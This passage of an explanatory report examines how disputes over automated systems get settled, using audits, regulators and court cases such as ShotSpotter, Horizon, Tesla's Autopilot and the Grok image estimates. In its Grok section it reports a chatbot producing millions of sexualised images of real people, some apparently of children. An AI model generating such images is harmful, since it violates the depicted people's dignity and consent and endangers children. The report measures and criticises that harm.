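SoundThinking argued that ShotSpotter had operational value because, during the same period, it had alerted police to over 800 gunshot victims and over 150 homicides beyond those reported to 911. If this is right, it matters more than anything else in the dispute. But the inspector general counted only 242 alerts that ended in a homicide report, so SoundThinking's claim would mean that nobody called 911 about more than 60 per cent of them. That share seems high, and it may be because some calls were logged as separate events. An auditor with the call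 records could check.

### New York's formula

New York's police had paid $45 million for ShotSpotter by June 2023. Their contract requires the system to detect 90 per cent of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers, and measures this as

published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + false negatives),

where a false negative is a shooting that the system picked up but dismissed as another noise. The New York City Comptroller pointed out that the formula ignores false alerts. It actually rewards them, because every alert counts as a success whether or not anyone fired a gun. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company published 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and dismissed 5, for a score of 78 per cent. With 200 more alerts for slamming doors, it would have scored 91 per cent and met the target.

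The formula also counts a missed shooting against the company only if the police confirm it, but counts alerts without confirmation. In the months the auditors sampled, the best citywide confirmation rate for alerts was a fifth. If the same share of Manhattan's alerts had been confirmed that month, the system would have detected 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41 per cent.

In June 2023 the police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, recorded 47 as unfounded, and found too little evidence to decide on the other 771. Judging by the police's log, between 13 and 95 per cent of the alerts were correct, depending on how many of the 771 were shootings.

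| Who counted | An alert is right if | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| SoundThinking, all customers | No customer reports it as a mistake | About 99.5% |
| New York police, June 2023, most generous reading | Officers don't record it as unfounded | 95% |
| New York police, June 2023, strictest reading | Officers find evidence or a witness | 13% |
| Chicago's inspector general | Officers record a gun-related crime | 10.9% |

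Even the generous reading implies ten times as many false alerts as the company's national figure. Data from one month in one city can't refute a national average, but it suggests that customers recognise more mistakes than the company counts.

The auditors also checked the claim that ShotSpotter gets officers to a shooting five minutes sooner. An earlier comparison had used 911 calls about all critical incidents, including robberies and burglaries. When the auditors compared alerts only with calls about shots fired outdoors, the advantage fell to 1 minute and 38 seconds. The police fairly replied that this leaves out the time a witness takes to call. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, which is the best evidence in the audit that the system gives police new information.

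The police rejected the main recommendation, which was to evaluate the system more fully before renewing the contract. They said investigators sometimes confirm a shooting later, although they don't count how often. They also said they were open to a better standard but the auditors had never proposed one, which seems a reasonable complaint. The vendor said the audit used the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive.

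The police went ahead with the renewal, but in February 2025 Brad Lander, then the comptroller, refused to register it over an extra one-year option that procurement rules did not allow. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) explains that the office may consider only whether a contract follows those rules, so the audit played no part in the decision. In the same statement, Lander said that ShotSpotter sends officers to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 per cent of the time. The audit doesn't support this, because the 87 per cent consists mostly of alerts that officers could neither confirm nor rule out.

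### After Chicago switched it off

Meanwhile, researchers had studied whether gunshot detection reduces crime. Chicago's inspector general cites a study of St. Louis, where police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80 per cent after the sensors arrived but crime did not fall significantly. A study of 68 large metropolitan counties found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

Mayor Brandon Johnson decided to end Chicago's ShotSpotter contract in 2024. WTTW News' *City Council Votes 34-14 to Endorse Effort* reports that the county's chief prosecutor had found that the system rarely led to prosecutions for gun crimes, and that the police superintendent objected to the mayor's decision. One member of the mayor's own working group told Daley and Blaisdell that the group thought the city needed some form of acoustic detection, but not ShotSpotter as it then operated.

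The sensors were turned off in September 2024. At a council hearing soon afterwards, the company and the police presented data that only partly supported the company's case. McDevitt reports that alerts without a 911 call were associated with faster responses than alerts with one, but not with more guns recovered, victims helped or suspects arrested.

The shutdown let researchers compare the city before and after, but the evidence so far is weak on both sides. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that emergency response times fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in the areas that lost their sensors. Response times for emergencies unrelated to gunfire fell too. That could mean officers had been losing time to alerts, or that something else changed in those years.

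The local news site CWB Chicago, which has been critical of the mayor, counted 95 shooting victims who seemed to have waited a long time for help in areas that once had sensors. *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection ‘pilot’* (Hecke, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of them died, compared with 21 per cent of all the people shot in the city this year. Some might have lived if an alert had brought help sooner. But an unreported shooting is more likely to be discovered if the victim dies, which would raise the death rate among the known cases. A fair comparison needs a similar count from the years when ShotSpotter was running.

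In November 2026, just over 72 per cent of voters backed bringing gunshot detection back in a non-binding referendum (Hecke, 2026, *Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago*). Two weeks later, the council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The city had already announced a pilot in six districts, and then said it was changing the plan (CBS News, *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*). A pilot could finally measure accuracy if the city included test shots and recorded what officers learned after the first visit.

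### Banjo: the missing algorithm

Banjo, a surveillance company, said its Live Time software could detect child abductions, active shooters and traffic accidents from video and social media. Utah halted a $20.7 million contract with the company in 2020, after journalists reported the chief executive's past crimes with a white supremacist group. The state auditor, John Dougall, then formed a commission to find out whether the software invaded privacy or discriminated.

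VentureBeat reports that Banjo told the commission it used no techniques that met the industry's definition of artificial intelligence. The auditor found no sign of Twitter data in Live Time, although Banjo had said it had an agreement to gather some. The attorney general's office had been impressed when the system helped to "solve" a simulated abduction, but it had never checked how the system did so, and Dougall thought a skilled operator might have solved it.

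The auditor found no algorithmic bias because there was no algorithm to test. Part of the evidence was the company's own statement, which deserves some caution because a firm under investigation for algorithmic bias has a reason to deny having an algorithm. But the statement contradicted the company's advertising, and the missing Twitter data is consistent with the statement. The finding doesn't rule out bias by a human operator watching the same cameras.

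Nobody contested the result. Attorney General Sean Reyes, whose office had backed Banjo, welcomed it as confirmation that there had been no discrimination. The state could have learned the main fact before signing the contract by asking for a demonstration on data Banjo had not chosen.

### Apple Card: the lender was right

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap in his household. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card and set the limits, denied that it considered applicants' sex.

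New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in the state, investigated. It interviewed people who had complained and obtained the bank's documents and its underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Outsiders could not have assembled that data from complaints on social media.

The department applied fair lending law, which prohibits both treating applicants differently because of their sex and using a neutral rule that disadvantages one sex without adequate business justification. In March 2021 it reported no evidence of either, and said that women and men with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results. The bank could cite ordinary reasons, such as income, debts and missed payments, for its decisions about the people who had complained. Spouses who share their money can still have different credit histories, for instance if one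 is only an authorised user of the other's card.

Heinemeier Hansson was therefore right about the two limits but had too little evidence for the cause. The finding also does not show that Apple Card is fair to women, because a lender can treat similar applicants alike and still give women lower limits overall if they have lower incomes or shorter credit histories on average. The department said unequal access to credit remained a problem and criticised the bank for explaining its decisions poorly.

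The bank had no reason to contest the main result. The people who had complained were not parties to the inquiry, and they couldn't rerun the analysis because the applicants' data stayed confidential. The department still settled the question of unlawful discrimination on the facts, but the public had to trust its calculations.

### Evolv: a settlement about advertising

Evolv, which sells weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals, advertised that its AI could tell weapons from harmless objects while people walked through without stopping. IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment, spent several years questioning these claims. The BBC reported in 2023 that IPVM had used a public records request to obtain the unpublished version of a university centre's test, in which the scanner missed large knives in 42 per cent of 24 walk-throughs. The public version left this out. Evolv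 said that publishing such details would help attackers.

The sample was small, so by the formula in the previous section the true rate could be between about 22 and 62 per cent. Even 22 per cent would be hard to reconcile with a promise to detect all weapons.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony from companies, and in 2023 it asked Evolv about its marketing. The legal test was whether the advertising was deceptive, and performance claims made without adequate evidence count as deceptive. The FTC therefore had to show only that Evolv had claimed more than its evidence supported, and didn't need to establish the scanner's exact error rate.

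In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had made false claims about its scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless items. According to the complaint, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner at a school and stabbed another student. When the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent.

Evolv settled on the day the FTC announced the case. It agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The company said the case concerned past marketing language, not whether its system worked. That understates the complaint, which described a knife the scanners missed. But no judge weighed the evidence, so there was no ruling on how often the scanners miss weapons.

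## Taking the dispute to court

Most lawsuits, like the one against Evolv, end without a trial. Only about 1 per cent of civil cases in US federal courts reach one. The parties settle many of the others, and judges dismiss some or decide them from written submissions. But a court that hears a case can make both sides hand over evidence, let each side's lawyers question the other's experts, and give a reasoned decision that both have to accept unless they appeal.

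### How a court reaches a finding

| Step | What happens | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The claimant shows that the system has harmed them or realistically threatens to | A researcher usually has no standing, and has to find affected people who are willing to sue |
| Burden of proof | The claimant has to show that their account is more likely than not | If the records are missing, the claimant usually loses |
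| Discovery (English courts call it disclosure) | Each side demands documents, data and sworn answers from the other | Months or years, and an expert to work out what to ask for |
| Protective order | Named experts examine secret material under agreed conditions | The experts may never be able to publish or reuse what they learn |
| Opposing experts | Each side's expert writes a report and answers hostile questions | High fees, and any concession can end up in the judgment |
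| Court-appointed expert | The judge picks a neutral expert, whom the parties usually pay | The investigator no longer controls the questions |

Discovery is often the main reason to sue, but a well-funded opponent can make it slow and expensive. One reader of Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an academic who has worked as an expert witness since the early 1990s, describes opponents who object that the records are irrelevant, confidential or too costly to produce, and then release them in stages. The claimant needs an expert to frame each request and sometimes to defend it before the judge. The same reader thinks judges need their own technical advisers, because the rules largely leave it to the parties to supply expertise. Judges in England and the United States can appoint experts, but American judges seldom do.

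The BOSCO, DRI and CCDH lawsuits were about access to code or data. The people in the following cases sued over what a system had done to them.

### Scores that no teacher could check

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved it. A teacher whose ratio was below −2 went into the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

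The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and several teachers sued the district in 2014. The district argued that they had to show someone had actually lost a job unlawfully. The court disagreed, holding that a realistic threat to the teachers' jobs was enough because they wanted an injunction rather than money. The 15 per cent target was good evidence of such a threat, as were letters telling teachers that the district was dismissing them over their scores.

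Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, was the teachers' main statistical expert. His findings appear in NEPC's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS*, a post by the teachers' other expert, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley. Rothstein ran a different model of the same general type on Houston's data and got quite different rankings. He found that scores varied widely from year to year, and that teachers with few students nearly always landed in the middle category. He also concluded that EVAAS scores were less precise than reported.

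The accuracy of the standard errors matters a lot for a teacher near the bottom. If they are right, an average teacher has about a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring below −2 by bad luck. If the true errors are one and a half times as large as assumed, that chance rises to about 9 per cent, and among 1,000 average teachers, about 91 would get the lowest rating instead of 23.

Rothstein could not check whether SAS had calculated any particular teacher's score correctly. The district refused to provide the code in discovery, saying that it was a trade secret and that the district didn't have it. After many months of negotiation over a protective order, SAS let Rothstein view the code on a laptop in its lawyer's office in San Francisco. He still couldn't reproduce the scores, because a long series of programs calculated each one from the results of every student in the district and, in some grades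 and years, every student in Texas.

To reproduce a score, an expert needs a working copy of the software version that produced it, all the input data, and permission to run the software on that data. Anyone negotiating a protective order should therefore ask for all three, not just permission to read the code. The order should also let the expert tell the court publicly whether the results matched.

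Rothstein's failure to reproduce the scores became the teachers' best argument. The judge, Stephen Smith, distinguished between whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly, with the right data and working software, and whether a correct score measured good teaching.

The district disputed little about the calculation. It conceded that mistakes could occur, that it never audited the scores, and that no teacher could replicate one. It had also told teachers that it would not recalculate a score after finding a mistake, because a new analysis would cost money and might change everybody else's results.

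Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith held that the teachers likewise had a right to test the accuracy of their scores.

This made the case much easier to prove. The teachers only had to show that they had no way to find out whether their scores were wrong, and the district's own answers in discovery established that. They could hardly have proved that even one score was wrong without the code and data.

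The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed but said the proper remedy was to overturn the policy while "leaving the trade secrets intact".

The teachers lost on the question of whether the scores measured good teaching. The law required only a rational connection between the scores and the district's goal of having effective teachers, and a crude measure can meet that standard. One of the teachers' own experts had conceded under questioning that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results.

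In May 2017 Smith allowed the claim about checking the scores to go to trial, but the case settled first. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the national union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they cannot independently test, and to pay $237,000 towards legal fees and expenses. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The teachers got most of what they wanted, but the case ended without a finding on whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly.

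### Horizon

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, used no AI, but people accused on the basis of its figures were in much the same position as people accused on the basis of an AI system's output. The Post Office relied on software that another company, Fujitsu, had built and maintained. Fujitsu kept the records of errors, and the subpostmasters who ran the branches could see little more than a total on a screen. The facts should have been easier to establish than they would be for a machine-learning model, since every sale of a stamp has one correct entry and an engineer can trace a bug to a line of code.

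When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held a trial about the Horizon software itself. He had to decide whether it contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, whether it was "robust", and whether Fujitsu could alter a branch's accounts remotely.

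The most important evidence came from two sets of Fujitsu records. The Known Error Log listed faults and workarounds for support staff, and a separate system held over 200,000 tickets on individual incidents. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the log, arguing that it was irrelevant and outside its control. When the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, got these records, he found that Fujitsu's own engineers had diagnosed faults that changed branch balances.

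The Post Office had originally acknowledged three such bugs. Its expert, Robert Worden, later agreed with Coyne that there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Requiring experts to produce a joint statement can narrow a dispute before trial, because neither expert wants to defend a weak position under questioning.

Worden still argued that Horizon was reliable overall, and calculated that bugs were too rare to explain the claimed losses. Fraser rejected the calculation because it rested on unsupported assumptions. Even if it had been sound, many of the people accused could still have been innocent. Suppose that 10,000 branches submit accounts every month, that a bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000, and that theft creates a real one in every 5,000. Then 99.99 per cent of accounts would be free of false shortfalls.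 But in a year there would be 12 false shortfalls and 24 real ones, so a third of the people the Post Office accused would be innocent.

The Post Office had also long denied that anyone could change branch accounts remotely. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that Fujitsu staff had done so without telling subpostmasters, and Fraser found that the staff could make such changes.

Fraser's judgment of 16 December 2019 went against the Post Office on almost everything. High Court of Justice's *Appendix 2 Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the bugs and the years they occurred. Post Office Inquiry's *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), written to advise the Post Office, identified one positive point: Fraser considered the current version "relatively robust". The Post Office was therefore broadly right about the software it was running in 2019, but that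 did not show that the earlier versions it had used to convict people were reliable.

Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, conclude that a party needs a realistic case supported by careful evidence. They were the claimants' barristers, but the trial supports their conclusion. The Post Office found it very hard to keep insisting that Horizon was reliable once the error logs were in court.

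The case nearly ended without this finding, because the parties settled for £57.75 million five days before the judgment. Fraser had already circulated a draft, however, and went on to publish it. Most of the money went to the claimants' lawyers and the investors who had paid for the case, leaving each claimant about £20,000 on average. Disclosure was incomplete throughout the trial. The Post Office handed over about 5,000 more versions of log entries three months after the hearings ended, though Fujitsu had previously said it didn't keep old versions.

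Fraser did not decide which branch shortfalls were false, because the settlement ended the individual claims. Appeal courts later overturned some of the convictions, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in May 2024.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law. Now, if a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked.

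That demand is harder to meet than it sounds, because the evidence of a malfunction is usually in logs that the defendant has never seen. A subpostmaster who knew of no other cases would have struggled to produce anything beyond their own word.

The presumption may nevertheless get too much of the blame for Horizon. The journalist who runs the Post Office Scandal blog knows of no case in which anyone cited the presumption against a subpostmaster. Courts may have made the assumption without saying so, but the failure to disclose the error logs probably did more harm. The old rule didn't guarantee much either. The expert witness who commented on the blog recalls a case in which a Marks & Spencer store detective certified that a computer was working normally.

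In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption. It proposed to cover evidence that software generates, such as evidence from Horizon and automated fraud detection, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. It worried about the effect on the many routine prosecutions, such as those for driving offences, that depend on computer records.

Baroness Chakrabarti then proposed abolishing the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill. Her amendment would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew it in March 2026 after discussions with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules. The bill had become an Act by May (UK Parliament, 2026). The presumption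 therefore survived, and any reform now depends on changes to those rules.

During the debate, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister listing countries with stricter requirements. German systems, for example, must pass formal tests before a court can rely on their output. He pointed out that criminal justice in these countries had "not ground to a halt". This is a fair answer to the worry about routine prosecutions, though a comparison would need figures on delays and costs.

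Baroness Kidron asked how a person accused because of a software fault could prove the fault without access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament. A new rule on the burden of proof would help such a person only if it came with a duty to disclose the logs. Lord Beamish said few records survived of Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks. Campaigners had to piece together how it had worked because the Post Office told him it had no information on the program. By March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal. Lord Beamish also said the Post Office had spent over £100 million defending Horizon.

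### The missing crash data

Tesla's Autopilot helps a driver steer, brake and keep a safe distance. In April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

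Their lawyers needed the car's data from just before the crash to find out what Autopilot had detected. Tesla said it did not have the full record. According to an August 2025 report in *The Washington Post*, the claimants obtained the Autopilot computer from the wrecked car, had its memory copied, and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had studied Tesla's systems for years. He found that the car had sent a "snapshot" of the collision to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Deleting a file often removes only the reference to it and leaves the contents in place, so he could recover the data from the chip.

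Tesla then found the copy on its servers. It said it had made an honest mistake and had not known the data was there, while the claimants accused it of hiding evidence. The verdict doesn't settle that argument, because the jury was deciding whether Tesla was liable for the crash. Either way, a deployer's statement that data does not exist may mean only that nobody has searched in the right place. An investigator who can obtain the device should have an expert copy its storage before anyone switches it on or updates it, and then ask the company for its record of what the device uploaded.

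Tesla blamed McGee alone, because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of the speed. The jury evidently gave this argument some weight, since in August 2025 it found Tesla only 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages.

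The verdict concerns one crash and Tesla's 2019 software, so it can't show how often Autopilot fails or how well the current system works. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). If it had accepted, there would have been no verdict, and the public might never have learned about the recovered data.

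Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports Tesla and argues that the verdict expands product liability law and that the punitive damages are excessive. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three states want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. Tesla could win on such legal points without anyone re-examining what the car detected.

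### Trade secrets before a European court

In Houston, SAS's trade secrets blocked the teachers until the court counted the secrecy against the district. European data protection law offers another way around trade secrecy. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and it refused to explain, citing its trade secrets.

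The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a woman was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be intelligible, so a company can't comply by sending a complicated formula. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the applicant's right to know against the company's interest in secrecy. National law can't rule out access to trade secrets in advance, as an Austrian provision generally did. The company no longer has the final say on what is secret, but the applicant may still not see everything the judge sees. How well this works will depend largely on whether the authority or court has someone who can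 understand the material.

The ruling is more useful for checking one decision than for auditing a whole system. Someone who learns that the company used an income of €12,000 when they earned €21,000 has found an error, but they can't tell how often the company makes such errors unless many other people request their explanations and pool the answers. The right also applies only to personal data in automated decisions of the kind the law covers, so it would not have given the subpostmasters Fujitsu's error log.

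### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It isn't clear whether the rule applies when a party presents a program's output without an expert, for instance through a police officer who only ran the program and printed a face match.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same tests to the output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal courts, published a version for comment in August 2025. The committee had voted 8 to 1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

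The comments divided mainly over three issues:

- Whether courts need the rule yet. Thomas Allman, a former corporate lawyer, called it premature in Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), because parties may not routinely offer such evidence without an expert. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that this is already happening, especially in criminal cases.
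- Whether it would make things worse. NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers, feared that a rule written for evidence without experts would encourage parties to leave them out. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that courts can already admit such evidence, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.
- What it should cover. Most people who commented thought that "machine-generated" was too broad.

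Roth seems to have the stronger case in the second argument, since a test that a party must pass is stricter than no test. But the defence lawyers' fear is understandable, because a judge could admit a vendor's own validation study and leave the defendant with nobody to cross-examine.

The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule. It redrafted the text so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. It would also have to give the other side notice. The committee planned to put the draft to technology experts at its autumn meeting, and would have to publish it for comment again before adopting it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for at least three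 years.

The most interesting part for investigators is the draft note, which tells judges to consider whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, whether the opposing party and outside evaluators can get access to it, for example through research licences, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. A vendor that forbids outside testing would make its product less useful to customers who need it in court, which might persuade some vendors to allow more testing.

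The redraft also replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. This answers the complaint about breadth, but an accounting program that records sales and adds them up arguably does none of these things. A prosecutor could therefore probably present figures from an American Horizon without meeting the new test.

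## Disputes over content moderation

A court can spend years on one crash or accounting system, but large platforms make millions of decisions a day about what to remove, hide or recommend, so few disputes about those decisions reach a judge. People who say a platform "fails to moderate" may also mean different things, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
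| Users see a lot of harmful content | A random sample of views, labelled under a published rule |
| The platform wrongly removed or hid a particular post or account | The post, the rule the platform applied and its record of the decision |
| A change to the platform had the effect the company claims | An experiment, with a log of everything else that changed meanwhile |

A platform can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, users might see hardly any hate speech because the platform removes posts so broadly that it also takes down many harmless ones.

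### How much harmful content people see

Platforms tend to report prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. To estimate it, a company samples views at random and has reviewers label the post shown in each. A post with a million views is far more likely to be sampled than a post with ten, which is appropriate if the aim is to measure what users experience. Facebook's first published figure for hate speech, for the third quarter of 2020, was 10 or 11 views per 10,000.

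Outside investigators rarely have a log of views, so they usually count posts. Suppose users view 10 million posts in a week, 100 times each on average, for 1 billion views. Under the platform's rule, 50,000 of these posts are hate speech. They get only 20 views each because the platform removes or demotes most of them early. A campaign group uses a broader definition that includes demeaning stereotypes and finds 200,000 such posts, also with 20 views each.

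| | Platform's definition | Campaign group's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts | 0.5% | 2% |
| Share of views | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The platform reports 0.1 per cent and the group reports 2 per cent, a twentyfold difference. Counting posts instead of views accounts for a factor of five, and using a different definition accounts for a factor of four. A full log of views would remove the difference in counting but not the difference in definitions. To deal with the latter, both sides could label the same few thousand posts under both definitions and publish the results.

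Counting views can also make a problem look larger. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram produced billions of impressions in the EU, or very roughly a thousand each. The Commission published these findings on 3 December, and Meta can still contest them.

Labelling mistakes can greatly distort estimates of how often users view violating content, because such views are rare. If 0.1 per cent of views are of violating content, and reviewers wrongly mark 0.5 per cent of the rest as violating, the measured prevalence will be about 0.6 per cent, six times the true figure. Anyone who publishes a prevalence estimate should therefore also publish how often a second reviewer disagreed with the first.

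### Three million images from Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that X had sued over earlier reports, estimated how many of these images were sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated over 11 days.

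With the help of an AI tool, CCDH classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It identified 101 as sexualised images of children. Scaled up to the full 4.6 million images, these counts give about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

The larger estimate has a margin of error of only about 1 per cent. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, so its 95 per cent range is much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000. The middle of that range is 23,000, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats it as a minimum, writing that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images. In addition, CCDH counted sexualised images of people who were likely children, and some of these may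 not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

The labelling rule probably affects the estimate more than chance does. CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and did not assess whether those people had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The 3 million could therefore include pictures that adults requested of themselves in swimwear. For the images of children, the greater risk is false positives. A tool that wrongly flagged one image in 200 would make about 100 mistakes in a sample of this size, so a person has to check every image it flags.

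*The New York Times* made a separate estimate, described in an article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The newspaper used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, and people then checked a selection of the results. Its conservative estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

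That is 200,000 a day, compared with CCDH's 273,000. The newspaper left out men and was cautious in its estimate, which may well explain the difference. Two teams using different methods got figures of the same order of magnitude, which is good evidence that there were millions of sexualised images. But neither team measured prevalence. X displays a view count on each post, so they could have estimated how often people saw the sampled images, but only X knows what share of all views that was.

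X had responded before either estimate appeared. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X said in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The statement didn't address the number of images. On 14 January X restricted the feature, though Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app still undressed people. X is in the best position to correct the estimates, since it can examine every image Grok posted there.

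In October, Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, published an update on the Grok investigation it had opened in January, together with a review of X's first quarterly report on hate and terror content. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, X was reviewing user reports faster, but Ofcom still doubted that the platform was removing illegal content effectively.

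The European Commission is also investigating Grok, and in early December Vergnolle still described the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its law. Regulators may never settle how many sexualised images Grok made, because they could find that X failed to assess or reduce an obvious risk whether the number was 1.8 million or 3 million.

### How Danny Mekić proved a shadow ban

A user who thinks a platform has wrongly restricted their account may not know whether the restriction exists. Platforms sometimes "shadow ban" people by hiding their posts or account from others without telling them.

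Danny Mekić, a doctoral researcher and privacy activist in the Netherlands, had criticised a proposed EU law against child abuse because he thought it would allow mass surveillance. In October 2023, other users told him they could no longer find him on X. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, X's automated system had flagged a post in which he linked to a news article containing the term "child porn".

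After X restricted a user's account, it first sent him a general reply saying that its automated systems might have triggered temporary restrictions. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that in January 2024 X told him it had restricted the account after wrongly associating his post with child sexual exploitation. X had by then lifted the restriction.

By then Mekić had sued, without a lawyer, under a simplified EU procedure for small claims. He asked for $1.87 in damages. X argued that the case was too complex for this procedure and really worth more than its €5,000 limit, according to the case note *Shadowbanned on X*. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) accepted the claim anyway. On 5 July 2024 it held that X had broken its contract with Mekić and breached the DSA, which requires platforms to give users a specific reason for a restriction and a direct way to contact them. In *The DSA’s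 first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) thought this was the first ruling on shadow banning under the DSA and the first award of damages.

The most important evidence was a letter from X, which established that the restriction existed, that an automated system had caused it and that it was a mistake. Other people's failed searches for Mekić's account suggested a restriction but couldn't prove it, because search results vary for many reasons. The judgment settles what happened to his account but doesn't show how often X makes this mistake.

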